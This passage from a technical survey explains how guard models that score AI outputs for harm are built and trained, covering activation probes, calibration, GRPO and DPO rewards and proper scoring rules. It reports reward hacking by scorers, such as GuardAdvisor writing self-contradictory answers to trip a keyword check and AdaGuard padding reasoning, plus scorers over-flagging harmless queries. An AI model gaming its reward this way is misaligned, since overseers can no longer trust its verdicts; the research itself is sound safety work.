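The model learns the vector w and the constant b. When the training data are pairs of answers, it learns to make σ(C_A − C_B) match how often people judge answer A more harmful than B, where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)). If A has a cost of 2.1 and B a cost of 0.4, the predicted probability that A is worse is σ(1.7) ≈ 0.85. This probability doesn't show whether either answer violates the policy, because adding 5 to every cost would leave every such probability unchanged. Safe RLHF therefore also used safe and unsafe labels.

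Computing a scalar this way may leave some of a language model's knowledge unused. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that classifiers predicting a label token outperformed those with such a scalar output on both prompts and responses, by a larger margin on prompts. The suggested explanation is that a written task description and familiar label words let the model draw on its knowledge of language.

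Activation classifiers use a similar formula on the generator's activations h_t at token t:

p_t = σ(w · h_t + b)

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) trained linear classifiers on a neural network's hidden states to study what its layers represent, and such classifiers are still called probes. Stream Qwen3Guard, a version of Qwen3Guard that labels every token, also classifies hidden states, but it uses the guard model's own rather than the generator's, so it works with any generator.

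A probe gives one score per token, and how a developer combines these scores can matter more than anything else. Kramár and colleagues tested several methods of combining them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, mostly ordinary code, after training the probes only on shorter prompts.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
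| Probe, mean over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, learned weights over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean fails because many low scores dilute a few high ones. If 50 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt score +10 and the rest score −1, the mean is −0.999. Taking the highest moving average fixes this, but a long harmless prompt has many chances to produce one high value. The windowed attention probe handles both problems at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of Gemini 2.5 Flash. It does much worse on multi-turn attacks, missing 26% of them. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also solved the length problem, but made training 22 times as expensive.

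The labels used to train a probe on responses apply to the whole exchange, but many harmful answers begin harmlessly, so ordinary training would push the probe to give those openings high scores too. Cunningham and colleagues average the raw scores over 16 tokens and give the positions with the highest averages the most weight in the loss. The probe can then give a harmless opening a low score and raise the score when the harm appears.

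### A number the model writes out

Asking a language model to rate an output from 1 to 10 requires no special access or training. But a rating of 8 means an 80% probability of a violation only if about 80 of every 100 outputs rated 8 violate the policy, which can only be checked against labels. The model may instead be using 8 to mean "quite serious" or "fairly sure". The rating can also change from one sample to the next. Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, gives a steadier number. For example, if the model writes 7 with probability 0.3, 8 with 0.5 and 9 with 0.2, the average is 7.9. This average also has to be checked against labels before it can be read as a probability.

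Written-out numbers can nevertheless do better than badly used token probabilities. In Huang and colleagues' test on the first ten tokens of a response, the squared error averaged over three generators and three data sets was 0.18 for written-out confidence, 0.19 for Qwen3Guard and 0.31 for Llama Guard 3. The guard models were at a disadvantage because they had learned to judge existing text, not to predict what comes next. The errors for written-out confidence also varied widely, from 0.04 to 0.37 depending on the generator and data set.

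Reinforcement learning can make a model's written score meaningful by rewarding the model when the score proves accurate. Decision models avoid the problem of interpreting a written score by returning probabilities over preset answers instead of text.

### LLaDA-Guard: how well each label explains the text

LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues presented in September 2026, reverses the usual question. A typical guard model estimates how likely the label "unsafe" is, given the text. LLaDA-Guard estimates how likely the text is, given each label, and compares the two:

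s = log p(response | prompt, unsafe) − log p(response | prompt, safe)

Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard from LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model that learns to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. The scorer hides a random 15% of the response, measures how well it can restore the hidden tokens under each label, and scales the result up to the full length. The scaled difference in log-probability between the labels is s, and the risk score is σ(s). Suppose the scorer hides 30 of 200 tokens and their total log-probability is 0.3 higher under "unsafe". Scaling by 200/30 gives s = 2.0 and a risk score of 0.88. Because scaling magnifies small differences on a few tokens, LLaDA-Guard averages over three random selections for each label. This takes six passes, while an ordinary guard model needs one.

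The conversion to a probability assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, as they were among the 40,000 training examples. If only 0.1% of a generator's outputs are harmful, the probability falls from 0.88 to about 0.7%, because the odds of 7.4 to 1 have to be multiplied by 0.001/0.999.

Training was entirely supervised. One part of the loss separates the two labels, and another rewards the model for restoring the text under the correct label, so it must account for every word, not just the most suspicious ones. This seems to make the model less dependent on the prompt. In the test with 250 safe responses, unsafe prompts raised its rate of "unsafe" verdicts by only 6 points.

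Lek and colleagues compared 13 guard models on seven data sets, and LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.0875. The table also gives the average ECE for the three data sets that contain responses, calculated from the study's results, and the average negative log-likelihood (NLL), which penalises confident mistakes especially heavily. Lower is better for both ECE and NLL.

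| Guard model | ECE, all seven sets | ECE, three response sets | NLL, all seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.0875 | 0.070 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.0951 | 0.122 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 0.1091 | 0.069 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.1181 | 0.065 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.1274 | 0.139 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.1384 | 0.089 | 0.48 |

Lek and colleagues also measured how often each model is wrong with over 90% confidence. They plot these rates without listing the values, and LLaDA-Guard's is among the lowest while Qwen3Guard's is substantially higher. The NLL column shows the same pattern. ECE alone is not enough, because Llama Guard 4 has a lower ECE than Qwen3Guard but more than three times its NLL, which suggests that some of Llama Guard 4's mistakes are extremely confident.

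LLaDA-Guard's calibration advantage is much smaller for scoring outputs than its average ECE suggests. Its lead comes from the data sets that contain only prompts, and WildGuard and Granite Guardian are just as well calibrated on the response sets. It is also unclear how much of the lead is due to the reversed question. When Lek and colleagues had the same model predict the label directly, it ranked outputs less well. However, they had trained the model for reconstruction, and they report no calibration results for the direct version.

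## Rewarding a scorer for correct verdicts

Most developers who train a scorer by reinforcement learning start by giving it a point for each verdict that matches the label. Whether such a scorer is better than one trained only by supervised learning depends heavily on the details of the reward and on which outputs are in the training set.

### One step of GRPO

GRPO compares the reward for each sampled answer with the average for its group. For example, the bank chatbot's reply about index funds is a "violation" under the clarified policy. The developer samples eight answers from the scorer. Six classify "in your position" as a suggestion and end in "violation". The other two end in "safe", on the grounds that the reply never tells the user to buy anything.

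With a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.433. An answer's advantage is its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / sd(R)

The six correct answers each get an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 ≈ +0.58, and the two wrong ones each get −0.75 / 0.433 ≈ −1.73. Every token in an answer, from the first word of the reasoning to the verdict, gets that answer's advantage.

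GRPO then limits how far one batch can move the scorer. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the new weights divided by its probability when the answer was sampled. Training maximises the average over tokens of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. *MedGuardBench* uses 0.2 for ε_low and 0.28 for ε_high. If a token in a correct answer had a probability of 0.50, there is no further gain from raising it above 0.64. If the token was in a wrong answer, there is no further gain from lowering it below 0.40. The looser upper limit gives rare good answers more room to grow.

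Since the reward depends only on the verdict, GRPO also reinforces bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct verdict. This is a bigger problem for scorers than for models that solve maths problems, because a yes-or-no guess is right about half the time.

### Why hard examples matter

If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The scorer then learns nothing from the group, though a KL penalty, if there is one, still pulls it towards the starting model. When the scorer is right with probability p, all eight rewards are equal with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is 10% when p is 0.75, 66% when p is 0.95 and 92% when p is 0.99, so as the scorer improves, more of the computation goes into groups it learns nothing from.

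*MedGuardBench* therefore chose its training cases in advance. It sampled eight answers per case from a supervised model and kept the cases where the answers disagreed or were all wrong. It also added about 1,000 hard cases, some of which changed a single fact about a patient. A group of entirely wrong answers contains no good answer to reinforce, so when all eight answers earned the same reward and it was below the maximum, *MedGuardBench* replaced the worst answer with a reference answer written by a larger model. For example, if the other seven answers earn 0 and the reference earns 1, the reference gets an advantage of +2.65.

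Choosing hard cases also selects mislabeled ones. If a good scorer disagrees with a wrong label in seven of eight samples, the case looks hard, and the one answer that matches the label gets the same advantage of +2.65. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives these errors more weight. In a group split seven to one, the average size of the advantages is 66% of that in an evenly split group, compared with 44% without the division. RSafe and GSPR, another guard model that reasons before answering, leave the division out. It makes sense to have someone read the cases where the scorer almost always disagrees with the label before training on them.

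### Format and verdict rewards in RSafe

A program can only reward a verdict that it can find. Zheng and colleagues told RSafe to put its reasoning between two markers and its final answer in a box, and combined two rewards:

R = α · format + (1 − α) · verdict

Each term is 0 or 1, and the verdict term is 0 if the format is wrong. An answer in the right format with the wrong verdict therefore still earns α. Zheng and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used about 10,000 examples from the training portions of six public data sets.

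On the test portions that contain responses, RSafe had an F1 of 0.92 on SafeRLHF, 0.83 on BeaverTails and 0.82 on XSTest. WildGuard, which doesn't reason and learned by supervised training, scored 0.93, 0.84 and 0.93. RSafe used far fewer training examples and came close on the first two sets, but it fell well behind on XSTest, where many harmless responses look harmful. On WildGuardTest, a set of prompts absent from RSafe's training data, it tied with Llama Guard at 0.77. When Zheng and colleagues gave RSafe that test's own list of categories, its F1 rose to 0.82 without retraining.

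### Rewarding the violated category

A scorer can guess "unsafe" and be right half the time, but it will seldom guess which of ten rules an output broke. Rewarding the category as well as the verdict therefore makes lucky answers rarer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, used the reward

R = F · (a · V + (1 − a) · C)

where V is 1 for the right verdict, C is 1 for the right category, a sets their relative weight and F depends on the format. If a is 0.5, an answer with the right verdict and the wrong category earns 0.5. Their training data covered 167 policies from 19 taxonomies, and each prompt contained only a sample of the relevant taxonomy's policies, so the scorer couldn't rely on a fixed list.

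F has to discourage poorly written answers as well as make the verdict easy to find. Li and colleagues saw answers that repeated themselves, switched between English and Chinese or rambled on after the reasoning had ended. They set F to 0 for repetition or mixed languages, and to 0.5 when the whole answer was at least 2.5 times as long as the reasoning. When rewarded only for RSafe's simpler format and a correct verdict, a model built on Qwen3-8B averaged 1,374 words per answer and mixed languages in 32% of answers. The stricter reward cut these figures to 172 words and 16%. Adding a short supervised stage first, with examples of good answers, cut them further to 78 words and 0.04%, so this stage was more effective against language mixing than the penalty.

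The category reward also needed that supervised stage to help the scorer identify the violated rule, and even then it barely changed verdict accuracy. On Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning with the verdict reward alone gave 85.5% accuracy on verdicts and 67.3% on categories. Adding the category reward and stricter format rules without the supervised stage lowered these to 82.3% and 54.1%. Including the supervised stage as well raised them to 85.7% and 78.3%.

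### Unequal penalties for misses and false alarms

With a plain reward of 0 or 1, a miss and a false alarm cost the same. A developer who considers misses worse can penalise them more. Suppose that, compared with the correct verdict, a false alarm loses c_F in reward and a miss loses c_M. If the probability of harm is q, the verdict "unsafe" earns more on average when

q > c_F / (c_F + c_M)

If misses and false alarms are penalized equally, the scorer should flag an output when it is more likely than not to be harmful. If the penalty for a miss is nine times the penalty for a false alarm, the scorer should flag any output with at least a 10% chance of being harmful.

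*MedGuardBench* subtracts 1.0 for a missed unsafe case and 0.3 for each wrongly flagged category, in addition to withholding the credit for a correct answer. If a case has only one possible risk, and the scorer would name it correctly when flagging the case, a miss loses about 3.4 and a false alarm with one wrong category loses 2.3. Flagging therefore gives the higher expected reward when the probability that the case is unsafe is above about 41%. Without the penalty for misses, that threshold would be about 49%. The penalty changes the threshold less than its size suggests because any wrong verdict already loses a lot of reward through the other terms.

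Training builds these penalties into the scorer's weights, so an operator who wants a different balance later has to retrain the scorer. With a good probability score, the operator would only have to move the threshold.

### Rewarding the choice to reason

Reasoning about every output is slow, and most outputs are easy to judge. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained *AdaGuard*, a guard model at Capital One, to decide when to reason. It judges users' inputs, not outputs, and is different from Feng and colleagues' guard for agents of the same name. The scorer receives a list of policies, about six on average in the reinforcement learning data. For each policy, it predicts whether the case is hard, and either reasons first or answers at once.

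Whenever the scorer reasons, the training procedure also samples an answer without reasoning and compares the two verdicts. The reward is +1.5 if reasoning corrected a wrong verdict, −1.25 if it turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and −0.75 if both verdicts are wrong. If both are right, the reasoning was unnecessary, and the reward is +1.0 on a hard case or +0.8 on an easy one. When trained without this comparison, the scorer soon reasoned about nearly every policy. Adding the comparison and a judge model that rates the reasoning lowered the share to about 37%, and F1 stayed at about 80.

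The judge's rating made reward hacking possible. A good rating multiplies the reward by up to 1.5, so the scorer could earn 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 for polished but needless reasoning on an easy case, more than the 1.0 for a correct answer without reasoning. Kazemi Rad and colleagues prevented this by capping the multiplier at 1 whenever reasoning made no difference. They also kept good writing from reducing the penalty for a wrong verdict.

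AdaGuard's average F1 across five public benchmarks and its paper's own policy test was 89.3 without reasoning, 89.7 when it always reasoned, and 90.3 when it chose whether to reason. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, which has five times as many parameters as AdaGuard, scored 90.5 at its lowest reasoning setting.

### GuardReasoner's preference pairs

GuardReasoner, the guard model from January 2025, also learned from its own right and wrong answers, but by preference optimisation. Its developers first fine-tuned a model on about 127,000 examples with reasoning written by GPT-4o. They then sampled several answers to each example, kept the examples that produced both right and wrong verdicts, and paired a right answer y⁺ with a wrong one y⁻. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs by minimising

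−log σ( β · [ log (p_θ(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log (p_θ(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x)) ] )

where p_ref is the frozen starting model, β sets how strongly the loss responds to differences from it, and σ turns the weighted difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the right answer gains probability relative to the wrong one. GuardReasoner's developers gave more weight to examples with more wrong answers.

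As in GRPO, examples on which all the answers agree contribute nothing. The main difference is that DPO uses a fixed set of answers, collected before this stage of training begins, while GRPO keeps sampling from the current scorer. DPO is therefore simpler to run and takes less compute, but late in training it may be correcting mistakes that the scorer no longer makes, and it can't correct new ones.

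### Does reinforcement learning beat supervised training?

Three of the studies report results after each stage. The table gives verdict accuracy in per cent, or F1 for AdaGuard. The MedGuardBench rows show two of its twelve models.

| Scorer and starting model | Untrained | Supervised only | Reinforcement learning only | Supervised, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSPR, Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3 | 81.9 | 82.3 | 85.7 |
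| GSPR, Qwen3-8B | 83.9 | 82.7 | 84.1 | 86.4 |
| AdaGuard, Gemma4-E4B | 74.8 | 76.5 | – | 80.1 |
| AdaGuard, Nemotron-Nano-4B | 26.8 | 46.3 | – | 64.5 |
| MedGuardBench, Qwen3-8B | 75.5 | 90.9 | – | 91.1 |
| MedGuardBench, ShieldGemma-2B | 67.2 | 90.1 | – | 79.9 |

Using both stages usually gives the best result, but the comparisons for GSPR and AdaGuard favour reinforcement learning. GSPR's supervised stage used only 1,383 examples, mainly to teach the form of the answer, so its results are weak evidence about supervised training on the full data. The gain also shrinks on policies that were not in training. On four data sets with such policies, the finished Qwen3-8B model scored 93.1% and the untrained one scored 92.7%.

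AdaGuard's reinforcement learning stage used different, harder cases than its supervised stage. Supervised training also had the side effect of making the Gemma model reason less. When the model could choose whether to reason, the share of policies it reasoned about fell from 22% to 0.4% after supervised training, then rose to 32% after reinforcement learning. Forcing the supervised model to reason improved its F1 on hard cases by 7 to 9 points, so part of the gain from reinforcement learning probably came from restoring reasoning.

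*MedGuardBench* is the most careful comparison, although it scores prescriptions rather than a generator's outputs. The scorer reads a patient's profile and a proposed prescription, decides whether the prescription is safe for that patient and flags any of 17 risks. The test covers 729 cases involving 11 drugs that were not in the training data. Each row below shows a model trained further from the same supervised version of Qwen3-4B.

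| Further training | Accuracy | Recall for unsafe cases | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 98.4% | 24.6% |
| One more round of the same supervised training | 86.3% | 97.9% | 26.3% |
| Context Unrolling | 90.3% | 97.1% | 17.1% |
| DPO | 88.8% | 88.1% | 10.6% |
| GRPO, without reference answers | 87.0% | 93.1% | 19.7% |
| GRPO, with reference answers | 91.5% | 95.5% | 12.9% |

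Context Unrolling, another form of supervised training, teaches the scorer to write out the evidence on each of the 17 risks before deciding whether to flag it. When the developers put the same checks in the prompt instead of training the scorer, false alarms barely fell.

GRPO improved on the supervised model's accuracy here only when the developers mixed in reference answers, which are a kind of supervision. The reference answers affected only about 5% of groups but raised accuracy by 4.5 points. This suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was in cases the scorer never got right by itself, where ordinary GRPO has no correct answer to reinforce.

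Across the twelve starting models, GRPO had higher accuracy than Context Unrolling on four and lower accuracy on eight. It had higher recall on nine, reaching 98.9% on two of them. Much of that recall came from flagging more outputs overall, including safe ones. On ShieldGemma-2B, GRPO raised recall from 95.3% to 98.4% but also raised the false positive rate from 15.4% to 40.1%. GRPO did best on risks that take several steps to spot, such as a penicillin allergy that makes a related antibiotic dangerous. On Qwen3-8B, its F1 for allergies and adverse reactions was 69, compared with 44 after supervised training and 47 after Context Unrolling.

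With 729 cases, the standard error of an accuracy near 90% is about one point, so the 0.2-point gain on Qwen3-8B could easily be chance, while the 10-point loss on ShieldGemma-2B is too large to be. The developers used one hand-set reward for all twelve models, and a reward tuned to each might have avoided such losses. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that reinforcement learning beats supervised training. A developer with plenty of labels should probably try better supervised examples first, then test whether reinforcement learning improves on the result at the false positive rate the operator can accept.

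### GuardAdvisor and a reward that could be gamed

Supervised training can make a scorer too cautious. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained GuardAdvisor on about 208,000 user queries from more than 55 public data sets. Like AdaGuard, it judges user queries rather than a generator's outputs. It labels each query harmful or harmless and explains why. As the amount of supervised data grew, the model caught more harmful queries but wrongly flagged more harmless ones, and its average accuracy hardly changed.

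Huang and colleagues then used GRPO on separate data. In the table, an answer counts as correct only if its explanation also matches its label.

| Training | Harmless queries judged correctly | Harmful queries judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.0% | 97.8% |
| With GRPO, including one new data set | 75.2% | 96.0% |
| With GRPO, including seven new data sets | 87.5% | 84.3% |
| With GRPO and balanced categories as well | 95.1% | 86.0% |

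If all the errors were wrong labels, on a million queries of which 1,000 are harmful, the supervised model would raise about 310,000 false alarms and miss 22 harmful queries. The finished model would raise about 49,000 false alarms and miss 140. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a miss does, though few operators could accept the supervised model.

The data seem to have mattered at least as much as GRPO. When the harmless queries used for GRPO resembled those from the supervised stage, the model earned nearly perfect rewards in training but became worse on harmless test queries. The improvement came when Huang and colleagues added unfamiliar data sets and balanced the categories, but they report no supervised model trained on the same mixture for comparison. The finished model, GuardAdvisor, averaged 90.5% over the two kinds of query, about the same as two supervised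 guard models, Granite Guardian (90.6%) and WildGuard (90.4%). It had a harder task, though, because it also had to explain its answers and note when a harmless query might lead a generator to make things up or misread a garbled question.

The reward itself needed a redesign. Huang and colleagues first tried rewarding answers for keywords that matched the reference, and within six training steps the reward was close to its maximum. The model had learned to write answers that contradicted themselves. One began by calling a query harmless, then explained that the query sought venues in the UK that skip legal age checks, and concluded that helping would be harmful. The keyword check found the word it was looking for and paid out. This is reward hacking by the scorer. (A generator can do something similar when a developer uses the scorer to train it.)

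Huang and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a judge model. An answer received a reward of 1 only if it contained exactly one valid label, the label was correct, and the explanation agreed with both the label and the reference explanation. The reward rose much more slowly, as one would expect if the model had to give better answers to increase it. A judge model can also reward bad answers, so it helps to read a sample of the highest-scoring answers during training.

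*MedGuardBench* reports a related problem from an early run. The scorer began flagging many risks at once, which raises the chance of including the right one, so the developers added the 0.3 penalty for each wrong flag. Rewards for naming categories nearly always need a penalty like this, because otherwise the scorer can increase its reward by naming every category.

When GuardAdvisor flags a query, it adds its explanation and passes both to the generator instead of blocking the query. The generator then answers under its own safety policy. If a user asks a creative assistant for a love scene, the advice can steer the assistant towards romantic but non-explicit writing, whereas a filter would have refused the request. In the same study, a judge compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with and without the advice. On garbled queries, the answer with the advice was better in 63% of comparisons and the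 answer without it in 34%. On queries that tested honesty about the generator's limits, the figures were 69% and 28%.

Those comparisons cover harmless queries, so they don't show that advice is as safe as blocking. Huang and colleagues prove that the added risk is at most the probability that the generator produces a harmful answer despite the warning. They argue that this probability is small. Forcing a refusal reduces it to zero, but the advisor then acts as a filter. For dangerous requests, an operator would need to measure how often the generator ignores the advice. The extra delay was between 2% and 10%, depending on how many queries were harmful.

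### Scores that pile up at zero and one

The main objection to rewarding correct verdicts is that the score can stop reflecting the risk. Suppose an output has a 70% chance of being harmful. A scorer that always answers "unsafe" to such outputs gets an average reward of 0.7. One that answers "unsafe" 70% of the time, matching the risk, gets only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Training therefore pushes the probability of "unsafe" towards 1, and the output ends up with the same score as one that has a 99% chance of being harmful. Reasoning before the verdict strengthens this effect, because the verdict is almost certain once the scorer has written its conclusion.

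*ResponseGuard* (July 2026) found that 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were zero or one. At a false positive rate of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. To see how a loss of this size can arise, suppose a guard flags 90% of harmful outputs and 10% of harmless ones, and gives every flagged output a score of exactly 1. No threshold can separate the correct flags from the false ones, so to get the false positive rate down to 1%, the operator would have to ignore nine in ten flags at random. That would cut recall from 90% to 9%. If the guard gave the same verdicts but its scores ranked the flags usefully, the operator could drop the most doubtful flags first and keep much more of the recall.

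Chegini and colleagues found the same trade-off in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), which tested models with and without reasoning on detecting unsafe content and hallucinations. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but at low false positive rates the models caught more cases when they answered directly. This held whether or not the models were fine-tuned on the task, so the problem isn't confined to reinforcement learning. A reward for accurate probabilities can remove the incentive to exaggerate, but it may not undo the effect of a conclusion the scorer has already written down.

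Reasoning is still useful when the verdict is difficult and a higher false positive rate is acceptable. When Zheng and colleagues removed the reasoning from RSafe, its F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.72 on BeaverTails and from 0.82 to 0.47 on XSTest. Written reasoning also gives a reviewer something to check, such as which rule the scorer applied and which words it relied on. But it can introduce errors. Late in AdaGuard's training on Gemma, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of the cases where the scorer used it and made a correct verdict wrong in about 17%.

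An operator can use both kinds of score. Chegini and colleagues found that a simple combination of the direct and reasoned scores recovered the strengths of each. Another option, used by OpenAI, is to have a reasoning model review only what a fast classifier picks out, which also saves time. Kazemi Rad and colleagues measured an average delay of 11.6 seconds per case with reasoning on every policy, compared with 2.6 seconds without it. Few users would wait 11.6 seconds for every answer, but the delay hardly matters in an audit of stored conversations.

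## Rewarding a scorer for accurate probabilities

To train a scorer to report accurate probabilities, the reward has to depend on the probability it reports. Suppose a scorer writes a verdict and its confidence, such as "unsafe, 80%", and the reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. "Unsafe, 51%" and "unsafe, 100%" both get a reward of 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it isn't, so the reward doesn't encourage the scorer to report doubt. Taking the score from the probability of the token "unsafe" doesn't help, because this reward pushes that probability towards 0 or 1, which is how reasoning guards end up with saturated scores.

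### Proper scoring rules

Penalising a scorer by the distance between its stated probability of harm, q, and the outcome, a, rewards exaggeration. Here a is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. If 70% of a group of similar outputs are harmful and the scorer gives each the same q, the average penalty is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1 rather than at the accurate value of 0.7.

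Squaring the distance solves the problem. The result, (q − a)², is the Brier score. If the true probability of harm is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when q = p, so the scorer does best by stating its true probability. A rule with this property is called strictly proper. In the example, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1. The second term measures the uncertainty that remains, and a scorer can reduce it only by getting better at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones. A scorer that gave every output the base rate would therefore do worse than one that could tell them apart, even if both were perfectly calibrated.

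The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −log q for a harmful output and −log(1 − q) for a harmless one, which is the usual loss in supervised training. Supervised training therefore already uses a proper scoring rule when it teaches a guard model to predict "safe" or "unsafe". Reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 removes this incentive to give accurate probabilities, and the methods below restore it.

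The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most at low probabilities, which matters when harm is rare. Suppose a scorer assigns 1% to outputs that have a 0.1% chance of being harmful. This adds only 0.00008 to its expected Brier penalty, compared with 0.01 for assigning 60% when the true chance is 50%. The mid-scale error is therefore penalized over 120 times as heavily under the Brier score, but only about three times as heavily under the logarithmic score. A scorer trained on the Brier score alone gains little from being accurate at the bottom of the scale, where most real outputs belong.

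The logarithmic score's drawback is that its penalty has no upper limit. If a scorer gives 0.9999 to a harmful output that an annotator mislabelled as harmless, the penalty is 9.2, whereas a Brier penalty never exceeds 1. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) add the two rules together, partly to keep a few wrong labels from dominating. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the sum still has no upper limit.

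### The RLCR reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine a reward for correctness with the Brier score. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons, gives an answer and states its confidence q that the answer is correct. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

For a verdict that is right 80% of the time, the possible rewards are:

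| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.60 |

If an answer is right with probability p and the model states probability q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q = p. The reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

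Without the correctness term, a scorer could get the highest possible reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer. Suppose it has to name which of ten rules an output broke, and its only reward is the negative Brier score of its confidence. It could name a rule that plainly doesn't apply, state a confidence of 0 and lose nothing, while an honest answer with an 80% chance of being right would lose 0.16 on average. With the correctness term, the honest answer earns 0.64 on average and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0.

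If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, the scorer could again earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer. A best guess with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given a probability of 0 would earn 0. Damani and colleagues' proof therefore covers only scoring rules with a limited penalty.

A scorer that only estimates the probability that an output is harmful doesn't need the correctness term, because the scorer can't change whether the output is harmful. The developer can leave out the verdict and use −(q − a)² as the whole reward. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this reward for forecasting. A 14-billion-parameter model estimates the probability of a future event, and its reward is the negative Brier score, computed once the outcome is known.

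### From confidence to a probability of harm

If a scorer gives its confidence in a verdict, an operator has to convert that confidence to a probability of harm before comparing it with a threshold. "Unsafe, 80%" means a 0.8 probability of harm, and "safe, 95%" means 0.05. Without the conversion, the output judged safe would look riskier than the one judged unsafe.

A verdict with a confidence below 50% contradicts itself. "Safe, 40%" means a 0.6 probability of harm, so under RLCR the scorer would raise its expected reward from 0.16 to 0.36 by switching to "unsafe, 60%". If such answers are common, the scorer probably needs more training or is using the number for something other than confidence in its verdict.

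The conversion fails when the confidence covers more than the verdict. "Unsafe, rule 7, 50%" may mean that the output is almost certainly harmful but could be breaking either rule 7 or rule 8. The scorer should then state separate confidences for the verdict and the rule.

If an operator samples several answers, it should convert each one to a probability that the output is unsafe and then average the probabilities. For example, "unsafe, 80%", "unsafe, 70%" and "safe, 60%" become 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, which average 0.63. When Damani and colleagues held the answer fixed and averaged the confidence over several samples of the analysis, the Brier score improved modestly.

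### RLCR's results

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table compares RLCR with training that rewards only correctness. AUROC measures how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The last column gives the average over six other data sets.

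| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, probability of answer tokens | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Correctness reward, separate supervised classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

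The model trained only for correctness is right 63% of the time and has an ECE of 0.37, and its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. These are exactly the results one would expect if it gave every answer 100% confidence. RLCR almost eliminates the calibration error but lowers accuracy by about one point.

Much of that improvement comes from learning the average success rate. A model with 62.1% accuracy that stated 0.62 every time would have a Brier score of 0.24, compared with RLCR's 0.21. The probability of the answer tokens was badly calibrated, but it ranked the answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did. An operator who only needs to pick out the riskiest outputs for review might therefore gain little from RLCR.

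In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, RLCR cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. The supervised classifier, which read the other model's solutions and predicted whether they were right, also reached 0.10 and ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. Adding a short supervised stage before RLCR closed the AUROC gap, but accuracy on other kinds of questions fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. On unfamiliar data, however, RLCR had a lower ECE than the classifier in both experiments. It also needs only one model, while the classifier is a second model of the same size.

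The reward improved calibration more than the extra reasoning about uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip that reasoning, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its answers were less than half as long. Adding the same reasoning to the model trained for correctness lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

These experiments suggest that a separately stated confidence could avoid saturated scores, since it can be low even when the model gives its answer tokens a probability near 1. However, none of the tasks involved moderation, and an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar data is too high for setting a threshold. A developer would need to measure calibration again for each new kind of output or policy.

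### Jev and other decision models

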